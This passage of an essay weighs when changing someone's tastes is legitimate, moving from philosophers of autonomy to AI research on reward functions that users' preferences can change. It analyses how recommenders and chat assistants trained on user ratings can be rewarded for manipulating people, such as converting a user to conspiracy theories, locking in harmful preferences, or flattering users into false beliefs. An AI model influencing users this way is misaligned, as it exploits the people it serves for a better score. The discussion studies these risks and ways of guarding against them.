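The disagreement with Ammann is about whether judging a change once, in advance, can replace judging it as it happens. Before taking the pill, the woman could judge only a description of what it is like to love jazz. Daniel could judge the music itself every week, and he could have stopped if he had noticed himself losing interest in his friends.

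Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming to love jazz has an 80 percent chance of improving her life by 10 and a 20 percent chance of making it worse by 20, because it would crowd out things she needs. The pill is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If she learned gradually and stopped at the first signs of trouble, she might lose only 5 in the bad case, so learning would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. Being able to stop is worth the difference, 3. But if learning also meant weeks of boredom that made her life worse by 4, it would be worth only 3 overall, and the pill would be the better choice. On this view, being able to stop is valuable, but she could reasonably give it up for something else.

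The commenter who mentioned cults also considered several simpler rules. One was that a change is illegitimate if it comes from physically rearranging the brain, as when an iron bar goes through someone's skull and alters his personality. But antidepressants also act on the brain and can change what people value, and the commenter didn't want to condemn them. Perhaps they are acceptable because patients take them voluntarily, but a patient might volunteer and then develop a psychosis that nobody could have predicted. The commenter also imagined people being paid a million dollars to take a pill that makes them slightly more murderous, with each dose making them more willing to take the next. They could sign an agreement limiting what their future selves may do, but their future selves might object to it. The commenter didn't know whether that would be legitimate.

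These cases count more strongly against the rule about the brain than against Ammann's criterion. Antidepressants usually take weeks to work, and a patient who dislikes the effects can ask her doctor to change the dose or help her stop. If the patient with the psychosis knew that rare and serious reactions were possible, her terrible outcome doesn't show that anyone treated her illegitimately.

Another commenter questioned the need for course-correction, suggesting that a change of values could be like crossing a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway would risk injury. The commenter added that both the person's present self and a wiser, better-informed future self might approve of such a change, and proposed calling it illegitimate but acceptable. Ammann saw the appeal, since people are sometimes better off committing themselves. But she doubted that there is a single wiser self to consult,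 and asked how anyone could know what it would approve of.

Her doubt matters a good deal if someone else wants to push a person onto the bridge, but less if he steps onto it himself. Patients agree to operations that no one can safely stop halfway, and their consent before the anaesthetic covers the hours when they can't object. It seems reasonable to let people give up the chance to change course in the same way, if they know what they are giving up and for how long, as the woman with the pill does.

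Suppose Elsa had also read a full account of the cult's methods and signed a form agreeing to them. Some philosophers would still deny that her later tastes were autonomous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a person isn't autonomous if her preferences form under other people's control, however freely she entered that situation. The usual objection is that this makes "autonomous" a label for ways of life that the theorist approves of. It would mean that a woman who thoughtfully joins a strict religious order isn't autonomous.

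But one can allow the religious order and the pill without accepting Elsa's form. The pill does one thing and then stops, while the cult keeps its influence over her and can use it to make her give up her sister as well as love jazz. To respect her consent, the cult would at least have to keep asking for it and let her go if she said no.

### A taste that began well

A process can also be faultless at the start and go wrong later. Weimer discusses Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who, after careful thought, makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. When she finds the experiment more dangerous than she had realised, she decides to end it but can't. She chose the desire autonomously, but it no longer seems to be under her control.

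A value can be a person's own even if she can't shed it. Martin Luther is supposed to have told the authorities that he could do no other, and his convictions were no less his own for that. In his 1993 paper, Mele proposed that a person autonomously keeps a desire only if she can shed it or doesn't rationally judge that she should. Luther meets this condition because he didn't judge that he should give up his convictions, but Alice fails it because she rationally judges that she should shed her desire and can't.

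Weimer thinks this is still too weak. He imagines another heroin user with exceptional willpower and access to good treatment. She could stop if she decided to, but the drug leaves her unable to think clearly about whether she should. Weimer therefore also requires that a person be able to recognise when new evidence calls for reconsidering a desire, and to reconsider it rationally. If someone had shown Luther reliable evidence that the passages he relied on were forgeries, and he had been unable even to consider it, we might begin to doubt that his convictions were under his control.

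This addition helps with Finley's case. Suppose Finley is spending the rent money on concerts. Finley can delete the app at any time, so the change is open to course-correction in one sense. But if videos fill every spare minute, Finley may never stop to think about deleting it. A similar worry applies to the man from the village if he grew up unable to take any other way of life seriously.

### When upbringing shapes the judge

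All these tests rely at some point on a person's own judgement, which past influences have also shaped. Suppose Daniel approves of his love of jazz because his parents taught him that educated people like it. To check whether that approval is really his own, we need another judgement, which his parents may also have shaped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a regress and adds that oppression can taint people's reflections as much as their everyday choices.

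The usual reply is to put conditions on the reflection, for example that nothing distorts it. This helps only if the conditions concern how well a person can reflect rather than where the ability came from. When a shopkeeper adds up a bill, we care whether she would notice a mistake, not who taught her arithmetic. Similarly, Daniel may be able to find fault with his standards even though he learned them from his parents. The comparison is limited because people agree far more about sums than about what is worth wanting.

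Quante suggests instead that we treat people as autonomous unless someone gives a reason to doubt it. We then don't have to certify Daniel's approval, his approval of that approval, and so on. The drugs are such a reason in Elsa's case, but parental influence is a weak one in Daniel's, because it applies to everyone.

This seems the best way to stop the regress, but it depends on people being free to raise challenges. In a closed community where everyone has learned that wives should put up with beatings, perhaps no one will. An outsider then has to be able to raise a challenge, and the person concerned has to be able to hear it.

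### Whether the past matters at all

Harry Frankfurt thought that if a person fully identifies with what moves her, it makes no difference how she came to be that way. Beth and Ann now have the same values and approve of them equally, so on this view, if Ann acts freely when she works late, Beth does too. One argument for this view is that nobody controls the circumstances that first shape them. Ann had no more control over her early life than Beth had over the dean's plot.

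Weimer finds this hard to accept, and thinks that only Ann has her values autonomously. Some philosophers try to reach the same conclusion about Beth without appealing to the history of her values. They argue that someone like her must have lost the ability to criticise herself. But the dean's experts could leave that ability intact, because they only need to make philosophy so central to Beth that she judges the rest of her life by it.

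Philosophers also disagree about why victims of brainwashing seem unfree. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes two explanations. One is that the victims lack ultimate control over what they do. If so, Ann should seem unfree too, since she also lacks ultimate control. The other is that manipulation has damaged their psychological capacities. If so, a Beth whose capacities are undamaged should seem as free as Ann, which is what Frankfurt thought.

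Frankfurt's view is more convincing about whether a person owns her values than about whether the change that produced them was legitimate. If Beth, still happily at work ten years later, asks for a key to the library on Sundays, it would be insulting to refuse on the ground that the wish isn't really hers. She may now own her values as fully as Ann does. But the dean still destroyed values that Beth had spent years thinking about, without asking her. Frankfurt could accept all of this, because he was writing about free action and responsibility. Whether the change was legitimate depends on what the dean did that night, and Beth's later contentment doesn't alter that.

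### Wants that producers create

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that as societies get richer, producers increasingly use advertising and salesmanship to create the wants they then satisfy. He called this the dependence effect. People usually defend production on the ground that it gives them what they want, but Galbraith thought this defence fails if production also creates the wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. We should be glad if someone finds him a shirt, but if making shirts stirs up the demons, it is less clear that making more shirts helps.

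Galbraith concluded that wants created this way are less urgent and deserve less weight, and that rich countries should spend more on public services, which hardly anyone advertises.

Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that Galbraith's starting point was true but his conclusion didn't follow. Hayek thought innate wants were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. People learn to want nearly everything else by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody would long to read novels if no one had written one, so writers also create the want they satisfy. If wants created this way were unimportant, literature and music would be unimportant too. Hayek also argued that producers are only one of many influences on what people want. Producers compete with each other, and none can decide what a consumer will end up wanting.

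Hayek is right that a want can be learned and still matter. None of the six people in the table was born with the taste in question, so a rule that discounts every learned want would discount Daniel's as much as Elsa's. But Galbraith can narrow his claim to wants that someone creates to profit from them. A novelist may also hope to make money, but readers can put the book down, and many novelists would rather write a good book than one that merely sells.

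Competition also protects people less than Hayek suggests when the competitors want the same thing. A man can choose freely between a brewer's advice and a distiller's, but both encourage him to drink because neither gains if he stays sober. Galbraith's complaint about public services is another example, because firms that compete fiercely with one another all advertise private goods.

### Many sources and one director

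The remaining difference between a culture and a cult depends less on how many people influence someone than on whether any of them is trying to steer that person's tastes. The man from the village learned from only a few dozen neighbours, but none of them had a plan for his musical tastes. A dictator's listeners would still be learning from one source even if he ran fifty radio stations.

Someone who learns from people with different aims can compare what they say. The refugee's neighbour thinks the choir is wonderful, but the refugee's colleague finds it stuffy and invites her to go dancing. If one of them exaggerates, the other may say so. Elsa can't make this kind of comparison at home, because nobody there tells her that jazz is overrated.

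A director can also respond to resistance. If the refugee finds the choir dull, its members will probably be disappointed and look for another singer. If Elsa finds jazz dull, the cult will try another way to make her love it, so her eventual love of it is weak evidence that it suits her. In an invented example, 50 out of 100 people would find something in jazz that they value, and the other 50 wouldn't. After a few months of ordinary listening, perhaps 40 of the first group and 5 of the second have come to love it. A person who loves it can then be fairly confident that it suits her, since it suits 40 of the 45 who love it. If a cult can make 48 people in each group love it, it suits only 48 of the 96 who do.

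Finley's case is mixed. Thousands of musicians and enthusiasts made the videos for many different reasons, and many of them would disagree about which records are good. But a single system selected which of their videos Finley would see, and one by someone who thinks jazz is overrated might never have reached the top of the page.

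## Writing acceptable influence into a machine's objective

Engineers train the system that picks Finley's videos to maximize an objective, such as total viewing time. If they want it to treat Finley's tastes fairly, they have to write that into the objective, which means deciding which tastes count. Finley has one set of tastes now, may have another in six months, and might have had yet another without the app. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways of choosing. They find that each one either risks rewarding a system for changing people in ways they don't want or lets it do very little.

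In one hypothetical case, a woman called Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice could end up eating badly and be sincerely content, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

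### Scores that depend on who gives them

Most methods of training AI systems to do what people want use a fixed reward function, which scores each of the system's actions. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change, including through the system's own actions.

At each step the world is in some situation s, and the user is in some cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences and anything else that affects how she judges things. The system takes an action a. The situation may then become s′ and her cognitive state θ′, with probability

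T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and she gives the step a score of

R_θ(s, a, s′)

The small θ is there because a person can score the same step differently in different states. They can also score steps they would experience only in another state. For example, a man who loathes gambling can say today how an app should treat him if he became a gambler, though he might disagree after becoming one.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon is the number of steps over which the system adds up scores. Sometimes one policy is best by the scores of every state the user could reach, and the designer can use it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which state's scores to use.

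Because θ also covers beliefs and moods, a change in θ need not be a change in preference. Someone who turns down a second breakfast because she is full still has the same tastes. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count such cases, but they note that current methods of learning a reward function from people's feedback can't reliably distinguish preferences from fullness or false beliefs. They also doubt that anyone could solve this by finding a person's one "true" reward function, which would require either a perfect account of her biases or an impossibly well-informed version of her.

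Whether a system influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed had the system done nothing. A policy influences her if it changes the probabilities of the states she passes through, relative to this baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences her. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect. For example, a system rewarded merely for acting unpredictably might change people a good deal without gaining anything from it.

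### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. The original Bob scores a step with conspiracy theories at −100, and the altered Bob scores it at +100. The original Bob scores a step in which the system does nothing at 10, and the altered Bob scores it at −100. (Those last two numbers come from a twin example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.)

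Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which means that Bob scores each step as the person he is when it begins. Over three steps, the totals are

conspiracy theories every time = −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

doing nothing = 10 + 10 + 10 = 30

so the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way. Over two steps, the conspiracy theories only break even at 0, and doing nothing wins with 20. Over n steps the totals are 100n − 200 and 10n, so exposure is the better policy whenever there are three steps or more. With 30 steps it wins by 2,800 to 300.

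The system converts Bob because he gives higher scores after the change than he ever would without it, even though nobody asked for a system that converts people. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a user who can change only once and can't change back. If the system can earn a higher average score after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the user.

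Adding up the scores to conclude that Bob gains more than he loses assumes that both selves use the same scale, as the sums for Daniel's ten evenings did. Perhaps the original Bob should have reported a lower score if he objects so strongly. A score of −300 would stop the system over three steps, because the total would be −300 + 100 + 100 = −100. But the altered Bob could then raise his own score to 200 and bring the total back to 100. Carroll and colleagues point out that these adjustments would never end.

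Real-time reward can even favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it. In another of their examples, the original user scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the altered user scores them at 25 and 20. Both would rather be left alone. But the altered user scores both options higher, so over three steps the system does best by influencing her twice and then leaving her alone. That earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for never influencing her.

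### The same numbers with music

Suppose Mina replaces Bob. She has never heard gamelan, the percussion music of Java and Bali, and an app can play it for her or leave her usual playlist alone. At first she hates gamelan and scores it at −100, while her usual playlist scores 10. Once she has grown to like gamelan, she scores it at 100 and the old playlist at −100, because going back would disappoint her so much. Gamelan again wins over three steps, with a total score of 100 to 30.

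The mathematics is the same, but many people who would want the system to leave Bob alone would be happy for Mina. Daniel, after all, slept through parts of his first jazz concert. If Mina had asked the app to broaden her taste, hardly anyone would object. But the model doesn't record whether she asked, knows what the app is doing, or can tell it to stop.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do now but will want to do once she has more energy. They are less sure about Diana than most people would be about Mina, because nudging her might serve her better self or might be paternalistic. But if it is right to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, a system that might face either case at random can't get both right with a general rule based only on the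 scores and how they change, because these are the same in both cases.

One reply is that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes Bob's case different. For example, users could score the changes themselves, as Carroll and colleagues suggest for future work. Mina might give +50 to becoming a lover of gamelan, and Bob might give −500 to becoming a conspiracy theorist. That would separate the two cases, but only if the designer uses the scores they give before they change. After his conversion, Bob might score it +500, much as Elsa might approve of what the cult did to her. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that designers could include everything relevant for a system used by millions of people in situations nobody foresaw.

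### Eight objectives and their answers for Bob

Bob's situation never changes, so we can write r(a, θ) for the score he gives action a in state θ. His state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t, and θₙ at the end. The sums in the table run over all steps. Where chance is involved, the system maximises the average total.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Conspiracy theories, three steps | Doing nothing, three steps | What it does |
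|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(aₜ, θₜ) | 100 | 30 | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | Σ r(aₜ, θₙ) | 300 | 30 | Converts Bob |
| Initial reward | Σ r(aₜ, θ₀) | −300 | 30 | Nothing |
| Privileged reward, original Bob chosen | Σ r(aₜ, θₚ) | −300 | 30 | Nothing |
| Privileged reward, altered Bob chosen | Σ r(aₜ, θₚ) | 300 | −300 | Converts Bob |
| Myopic reward | r(aₜ, θₜ), one step at a time | −100 at the first step | 10 at the first step | Nothing |
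| Natural shifts reward | Σ r(aₜ, θ), averaged over the states likely under inaction | −300 | 30 | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(aₜ, θₜ), with no influence allowed | Not allowed | 30 | Nothing |
| ParetoUD | No single total, since every self must approve | Not allowed | Allowed | Nothing |

Under most of these objectives, the machine leaves Bob alone, which seems right. But under some of them it would leave him alone even if the influence were good for him, and under others it would do harm in slightly different cases.

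### Judging at the end, or one step at a time

Final reward uses the person's final preferences to score everything that came before, on the grounds that people often judge better in hindsight. In Bob's case, however, this makes converting him the higher-scoring choice even over a single step, because the altered Bob scores the exposure at 100, while the original Bob, if left alone, scores inaction at only 10. The original Bob's objection, which would lower the total under real-time reward, has no effect under final reward, and neither does the first Alice's horror once she is content.

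Carroll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, resembles final reward. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Because people judge an answer after reading it, a flattering or persuasive answer can earn a better rating through its effect on them. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues found in 2026 that users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false. But the resemblance depends on simplifying assumptions. Real ratings come from many people in many states of mind, so Carroll and colleagues expect the result to be a mixture that fits none of the eight objectives neatly, and they think it would probably create influence incentives too.

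Converting Bob increases the reward only from the third step, so a designer might shorten the horizon. The shortest option, myopic reward, counts only the present step. This protects the original Bob, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps feeding him conspiracy theories for a reward of 100 per step.

A short horizon can also encourage influence that a longer one would discourage. Clickbait scores well at once and disillusions people only later, so a myopic recommender would always choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender with a longer horizon might learn to make people addicted because that raises its score. No single horizon removes every incentive to influence people, and changing the horizon to remove one may introduce another.

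It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. In 2016 YouTube ranked each video by how long it expected the viewer to keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that a system that chooses one video at a time like this will end up choosing as a long-horizon system would if engineers repeatedly deploy it and retrain it on the results of its own choices, and its predictions become accurate enough. Finley's feed could therefore favour videos that gradually create a jazz obsessive, even if its designers believed it was only picking the next video.

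### Keeping to one self's wishes

Initial reward scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start. The system gains nothing by satisfying preferences acquired later, which protects the original Bob, but it can still have a reason to change someone. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one. If he somehow stopped believing the theories, the system would do best by its objective by drawing him back into them.

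Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could keep a whole society's values from changing. Learning Bob's preferences again every few months might not help, because if his feed has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy content. In a less dramatic example, a therapy chatbot learns what a user called Charlie wants while he approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. It may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

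Lock-in can also stop people from finding out what they might like. Carroll and colleagues imagine a video game in which a person and a robot cook soup together. The player enjoys only delivering finished soups, but doing any task makes her enjoy it more. If θ is her liking for carrying onions, on a scale from 0 to 1, then each onion she delivers changes it to

(1 + θ) / 2

so a single onion takes her from 0 to 1/2. If the robot's objective is to satisfy her original preferences, it has a reason to block her way to the onions, even when using one would help them win.

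With real-time reward, the robot would do the opposite. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves carrying onions can enjoy three deliveries per soup instead of one. The robot would therefore block the plates until she gave in and carried onions. In both versions it interferes with what she can try, although the task is harmless and she might have come to enjoy it on her own.

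Optimizing initial reward doesn't even guarantee that people keep the preferences they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. He does nothing about it until his AI assistant encourages him. Becoming a poet changes his preferences. He now hates the life and scores it at −10 a step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still acts on his original ambition.

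Under privileged reward, the designer chooses one state, θₚ, and uses its scores throughout. The choice could be an idealised version of the user, or the user on a good day. This works if the designer chooses well, but the objective doesn't specify how to choose. It can also go wrong as in Derek's case, because acting on the chosen self's wishes may turn the real person into someone who hates the result.

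### Ordinary drift as the standard

Natural shifts reward is an attempt to avoid lock-in without rewarding the system for the changes it makes. It scores each action by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing. In symbols, the system maximises

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × r(aₜ, θ)

so each possible state counts in proportion to its probability under inaction.

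This objective is attractive because people's tastes change anyway, as friends introduce them to music, or as they move house or get older. A system may follow those changes but isn't rewarded for tastes it has created itself. The objective also doesn't require anyone to say which tastes are good. If we accept the changes that ordinary cultural exposure causes, the objective allows for them too.

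Suppose that Mina has friends who play gamelan, and that p is the chance that they would have brought her round to it by a given step without the app. The two options are then worth

gamelan = 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

usual playlist = −100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 110p

The app introduces Mina to gamelan only if p is above 11/31, or about 35 percent, which means she had a fair chance of coming to love it anyway. If nobody near her has heard of it, p is close to zero and the app keeps to the old playlist, even though that is when an introduction would make the most difference.

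The same calculation leads the system to show Bob conspiracy theories, even if he doesn't yet believe any. If his friends have a 40 percent chance of drawing him into them, showing them to him scores −20 and doing nothing scores −34. The baseline includes whatever would have happened without the system, and ordinary drift can make people lonelier or more gullible as well as more cultivated. Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the assistant, so the natural shifts reward also pushes him into the life he hates.

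Constrained real-time reward is stricter. The system maximises the scores people give at the time, but may use only policies under which their preferences develop exactly as they would have if it had done nothing. This rules out influence by definition, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only policy left is to do nothing. It also rules out improvements that some users want, since people go to a therapy chatbot or an educational assistant hoping to think differently afterwards.

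Both objectives need a definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a system whose job is to choose. A video app that shows no videos is useless, and showing the newest or most popular ones first would also affect people's tastes. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show it, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. A company could exploit the vagueness by using last year's algorithm as its baseline, so that the old algorithm's effects on people would count as natural. Carroll and colleagues also accept that preferences and the ways they change would have to be learned from data, though their examples assume that both are known.

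### Penalising change, or not rewarding it

Some of the same researchers had tried something like this in 2022, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Carroll and co-authors worked with simulated users, whose preferences the system had to infer from their past choices. They assumed that people are more likely to choose an option the more they like it, and used the choices to estimate both what users wanted and how their wants changed.

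A penalty could remove the system's incentive to convert Bob. Suppose we add a rule that the system loses λ points for each step that Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps he begins two of them that way, so converting him earns 100 − 2λ, which is less than the 30 for doing nothing if λ is above 35. Longer horizons need a larger penalty, but 90 points per step is enough for any of them. Unlike an outright ban, a small penalty would still allow changes with large benefits. But the same penalty that protects Bob would also stop the system from introducing Mina to gamelan, so somebody still has to decide which changes to penalize.

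Another 2022 proposal, by Farquhar and co-authors, uses what they call path-specific objectives. A song can raise a system's score by pleasing Mina as she is, or by changing her so that later songs please her more. Under a path-specific objective, the system gets credit for the first effect but not the second, so it has no incentive to change her.

An app that isn't rewarded for changing Mina's taste may still change it. If the songs that please her most today also happen to narrow her taste, the app will narrow it by playing them. Carroll and colleagues explain that methods that remove the reward assume accidental side effects are usually milder than rewarded influence. Farquhar and co-authors formalized this idea as a property called stability, which their own simulated recommender lacked. That is why Carroll and colleagues include side effects in their definition of an influence incentive.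 Removing the reward for changing people is still worth doing, because a system rewarded for a change will tend to find ways to bring it about. But removing it doesn't ensure that people's tastes stay the same or change for the better.

### Approval from every possible self

ParetoUD, the last of the eight objectives, doesn't try to avoid influence. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". The system may follow a policy π only if every state the user could reach would score it at least as highly as doing nothing. If V(π, θ) is the total that state θ gives to policy π, the condition is

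V(π, θ) ≥ V(inaction, θ) for every θ

The system follows a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the rule with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Whichever career Taylor ended up in, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but the cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career, though the rule doesn't settle which. One advantage over real-time reward is that the rule doesn't require comparing one self's points with another's, because each self only compares two policies on its own scale.

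The rule often permits only inaction because any one self can veto a policy. Over three steps, the original Bob scores being left alone at 30, and each step with conspiracy theories lowers his total by 110, so he would veto even one. That is a good result for Bob, but Mina has the same numbers. The app could never play her any gamelan, because the gamelan lover she might become can't overrule the Mina who hates it.

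The rule gives a veto to every version of the user that the system could produce, even versions that never come to exist. The better a system is at changing people, the more versions its designer needs approval from. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him drink less. If the chatbot could also have turned him into someone who loves drinking more than anything, that hypothetical drinker can veto the help. The designer could exclude that version of him, but would then be choosing whose preferences count, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

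The app may sometimes be allowed to change Mina's taste in small steps. Suppose it could play her a pop song with a gamelan part. The original Mina scores the song at 12 and the usual playlist at 10, while the Mina who loves gamelan scores them at 0 and −100, so both prefer the song. If those are the only two states she could reach, the app may play it, and she might eventually come to like gamelan through a series of songs that she enjoyed from the start. Daniel's route to jazz would not qualify, because he was bored at first.

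If only inaction passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. But they don't think designers must wait for a perfect objective. People often do an acceptable job of helping friends and children whose preferences are changing, without a theory of which self to serve. Unlike the system, though, a friend can notice that Mina is miserable and turn the music off, even if no one told him in advance that her misery mattered.

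### Steering the change as it happens

Kanwal and Tran propose to treat the whole process as a control problem. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the target and adjusts the heat, so its designer doesn't have to plan every burst of heat in advance. Their approach, which they call Constructive Alignment, would similarly regulate a system's effect on how people's preferences develop over months and years. They count both the system's actions and the design of the interaction as controls. For example, a feed that stops after ten videos may affect Finley differently from one that never ends, even if the first ten videos are the same.

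Carroll and colleagues represent all of a person's preferences with a single θ. A designer who used Kanwal and Tran's layers of preference instead could allow more change in musical taste than in a person's values or sense of who he is. This would treat Mina and Bob differently and get both cases right, but Elsa's cult also began with a taste in music. A system that allows a change because it affects only a taste therefore has to keep checking that the change hasn't spread to the rest of the person's life.

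Kanwal and Tran want people's preferences to develop in ways that they endorse on reflection. They also want the changes to be coherent, well grounded in knowledge and safe from manipulation, and to give people more power over an uncertain future. Endorsement on reflection requires more than a high score. The altered Bob gives his feed +100, but he might think differently after learning that the system chose that feed because conspiracy theorists are easier to please.

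If the later self is the one who has to endorse the change, though, a system could meet the requirement by making Bob proud of his conversion, as a skilled cult could with Elsa. Using endorsement as a limit is still better than using it as a target, because the system then gains nothing by producing more approval than the limit requires. To rule out pride that the system itself produced, the designer has to rely on the condition about manipulation. That requires a test a machine can apply, and the tests philosophers have proposed give different results for Elsa.

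The advantage of control is that the designer doesn't have to settle everything beforehand. The app could play Mina a little gamelan, ask her after a month whether she wants to go on, and stop if she says no. That gives her some of the course-correction Ammann looks for, and the same check would have revealed Derek's misery early. But if the app asks Mina every month whether she is enjoying gamelan, the question itself may lead her to think of herself as someone who does.

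## Whether machines should meet the same standard as cultures

People expect the designers of an app to justify how it affects Mina's tastes, though nobody would expect a friend to justify asking her every month whether she was enjoying gamelan. People disagree about how much justification is enough. Some would hold machines to the same standard as any other influence, and some to a stricter one. Others add that a machine can wrong people by keeping their tastes from changing.

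### One standard for everyone

The case for a single standard is that the legitimacy of a change in taste depends on what happened to the person. Suppose two women come to love jazz over the same six weeks, hearing the same records in the same order. A radio presenter who has read one woman's letters picks her records, and software picks the other's. The presenter and the company that owns the software both want a loyal listener. If both women know equally well what is going on and can stop just as easily, the same thing has happened to both, and it is hard to see why the software's listener has more to complain about.

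People also often shape each other's tastes on purpose. A publisher may launch a series of cheap classics to create readers for them. Schools teach children to sing, and governments fund orchestras and films partly so that citizens will value a national culture. A reader of Ammann's essays commented that powerful people have caused much of the change in human values for their own selfish ends, for example when leaders stirred up jingoism. The reader also suspected employers of teaching people to value professional success beyond the money and the pleasure of the work. Ammann agreed, and added that nobody can fully escape the ideology around them, though some processes may help people push beyond it. A fair comparison would therefore set machines beside cultures as they are, including these deliberate attempts to shape people's tastes.

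A rule that applied only to machines could have odd results. If the law stopped software from selecting for obsession, a company might hire people to do it instead. A chatbot that helped a man drink less would also face a stricter test than a brewery's billboard.

A standard that applies to both machines and cultures can still be strict. Elsa's cult fails it, and a feed that treated Finley the way the cult treated Elsa would fail for the same reasons. Someone who favors a single standard might conclude that we have been too lenient with advertisers.

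The standard could still vary with the job. A music teacher may try to change what her pupils like, but a waiter who tried to change his customers' politics would be overstepping. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. It rejects simply matching a user's preferences, partly because it is unclear what that means once her preferences change or conflict. On this view a general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, and presumably a tutoring program should meet a tutor's.

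This works best for familiar roles, but a video feed does part of a librarian's job and part of a television scheduler's. It would be odd for a librarian to recommend books to keep people in the building longer, but schedulers have always tried to stop viewers from switching off. Finley's feed therefore looks worse compared with a librarian than with a scheduler, and somebody has to decide which comparison is right.

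### Grounds for a stricter standard

The best argument for a stricter standard for machines is that we tolerate a lot of human influence because it is slow, clumsy and divided among many people. Similarly, anyone may notice who walks past their window, but this doesn't mean that a company may record everyone who walks down every street. If machines remove the limits that made human influence tolerable, a standard that worked for people could allow much more harm. The strength of this argument depends on how machines differ from people.

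**Optimisation against one individual.** A poster is the same for everyone who passes it, while a feed adjusts to Finley and then to Finley's response. This is a difference of kind, because an influence that responds can work round resistance. But it doesn't separate machines from people, since confidence tricksters and cults adjust to their victims too. Machines mainly make this easier, because software can adjust to millions of people at once. The evidence that tailoring makes today's systems more powerful is also mixed. For example, the chatbots that out-argued champion debaters seem to have done so mostly by writing more.

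Speed is a difference of degree, but it matters because people rely on others to notice how they are changing. Suppose Finley's sister visits once a month. If the obsession takes a year to develop, she has about twelve chances to remark on it, but if it takes two weeks, she may have none. People can also change each other quickly, so a fast change calls for more care whether a person or a machine causes it. Researchers haven't yet shown that feeds change tastes quickly.

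**Reach.** Whether an app treated Finley acceptably doesn't depend on how many other people it influences. But if one setting moves the tastes of 200 million people in the same direction, few people may be left who remember the old taste and can tell the others what they are missing. Radio, television and state schools have long had great reach, so this is also a difference of degree. One change is that only Finley sees Finley's feed, whereas a critic could watch the same television programme as everyone else.

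**A single source in place of many.** The number of independent sources is also a matter of degree. A village with one priest and one teacher may offer less variety than a narrow feed. A rule based on the number of sources should apply to whoever dominates what a person sees and hears, which might include a state broadcaster but not a music app the person opens once a week.

People also hide their aims, so secrecy alone doesn't set machines apart. But a neighbour who plays jazz with the secret aim of converting Finley knows the plan and could confess it. A recommender may come to favour videos that make viewers obsessive without anyone at the company intending or noticing it, and then even an honest company couldn't tell Finley. This is closer to a difference of kind. Cultures also change people in ways nobody understands, but usually no process selects those changes because they are profitable.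 It seems reasonable to require companies to test for such effects, since asking the designers what they intended won't reveal them.

Friends and parents live with the tastes they pass on, but a recommender doesn't. The friend who took Daniel to the concert loves jazz himself, and if Daniel becomes a bore about it, the friend has to listen. A recommender has no life that jazz could make better or worse. Some people who influence others' tastes can also avoid the results, as a tobacco executive does by not smoking. The law can make businesses bear some of the results of what they do, for example through liability for harm, and it could do the same for apps. But it can't easily give an app the friend's experience of living with jazz, which is why he recommends it.

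Differences of degree can also add up. Television couldn't respond to individual viewers, and cults recruit slowly, but a feed can reach as many people as television and respond to each of them as a cult can. That combination is a good reason to examine feeds more closely than posters or neighbours, though a human organisation with the same powers would deserve the same scrutiny.

### Hardened against familiar changes

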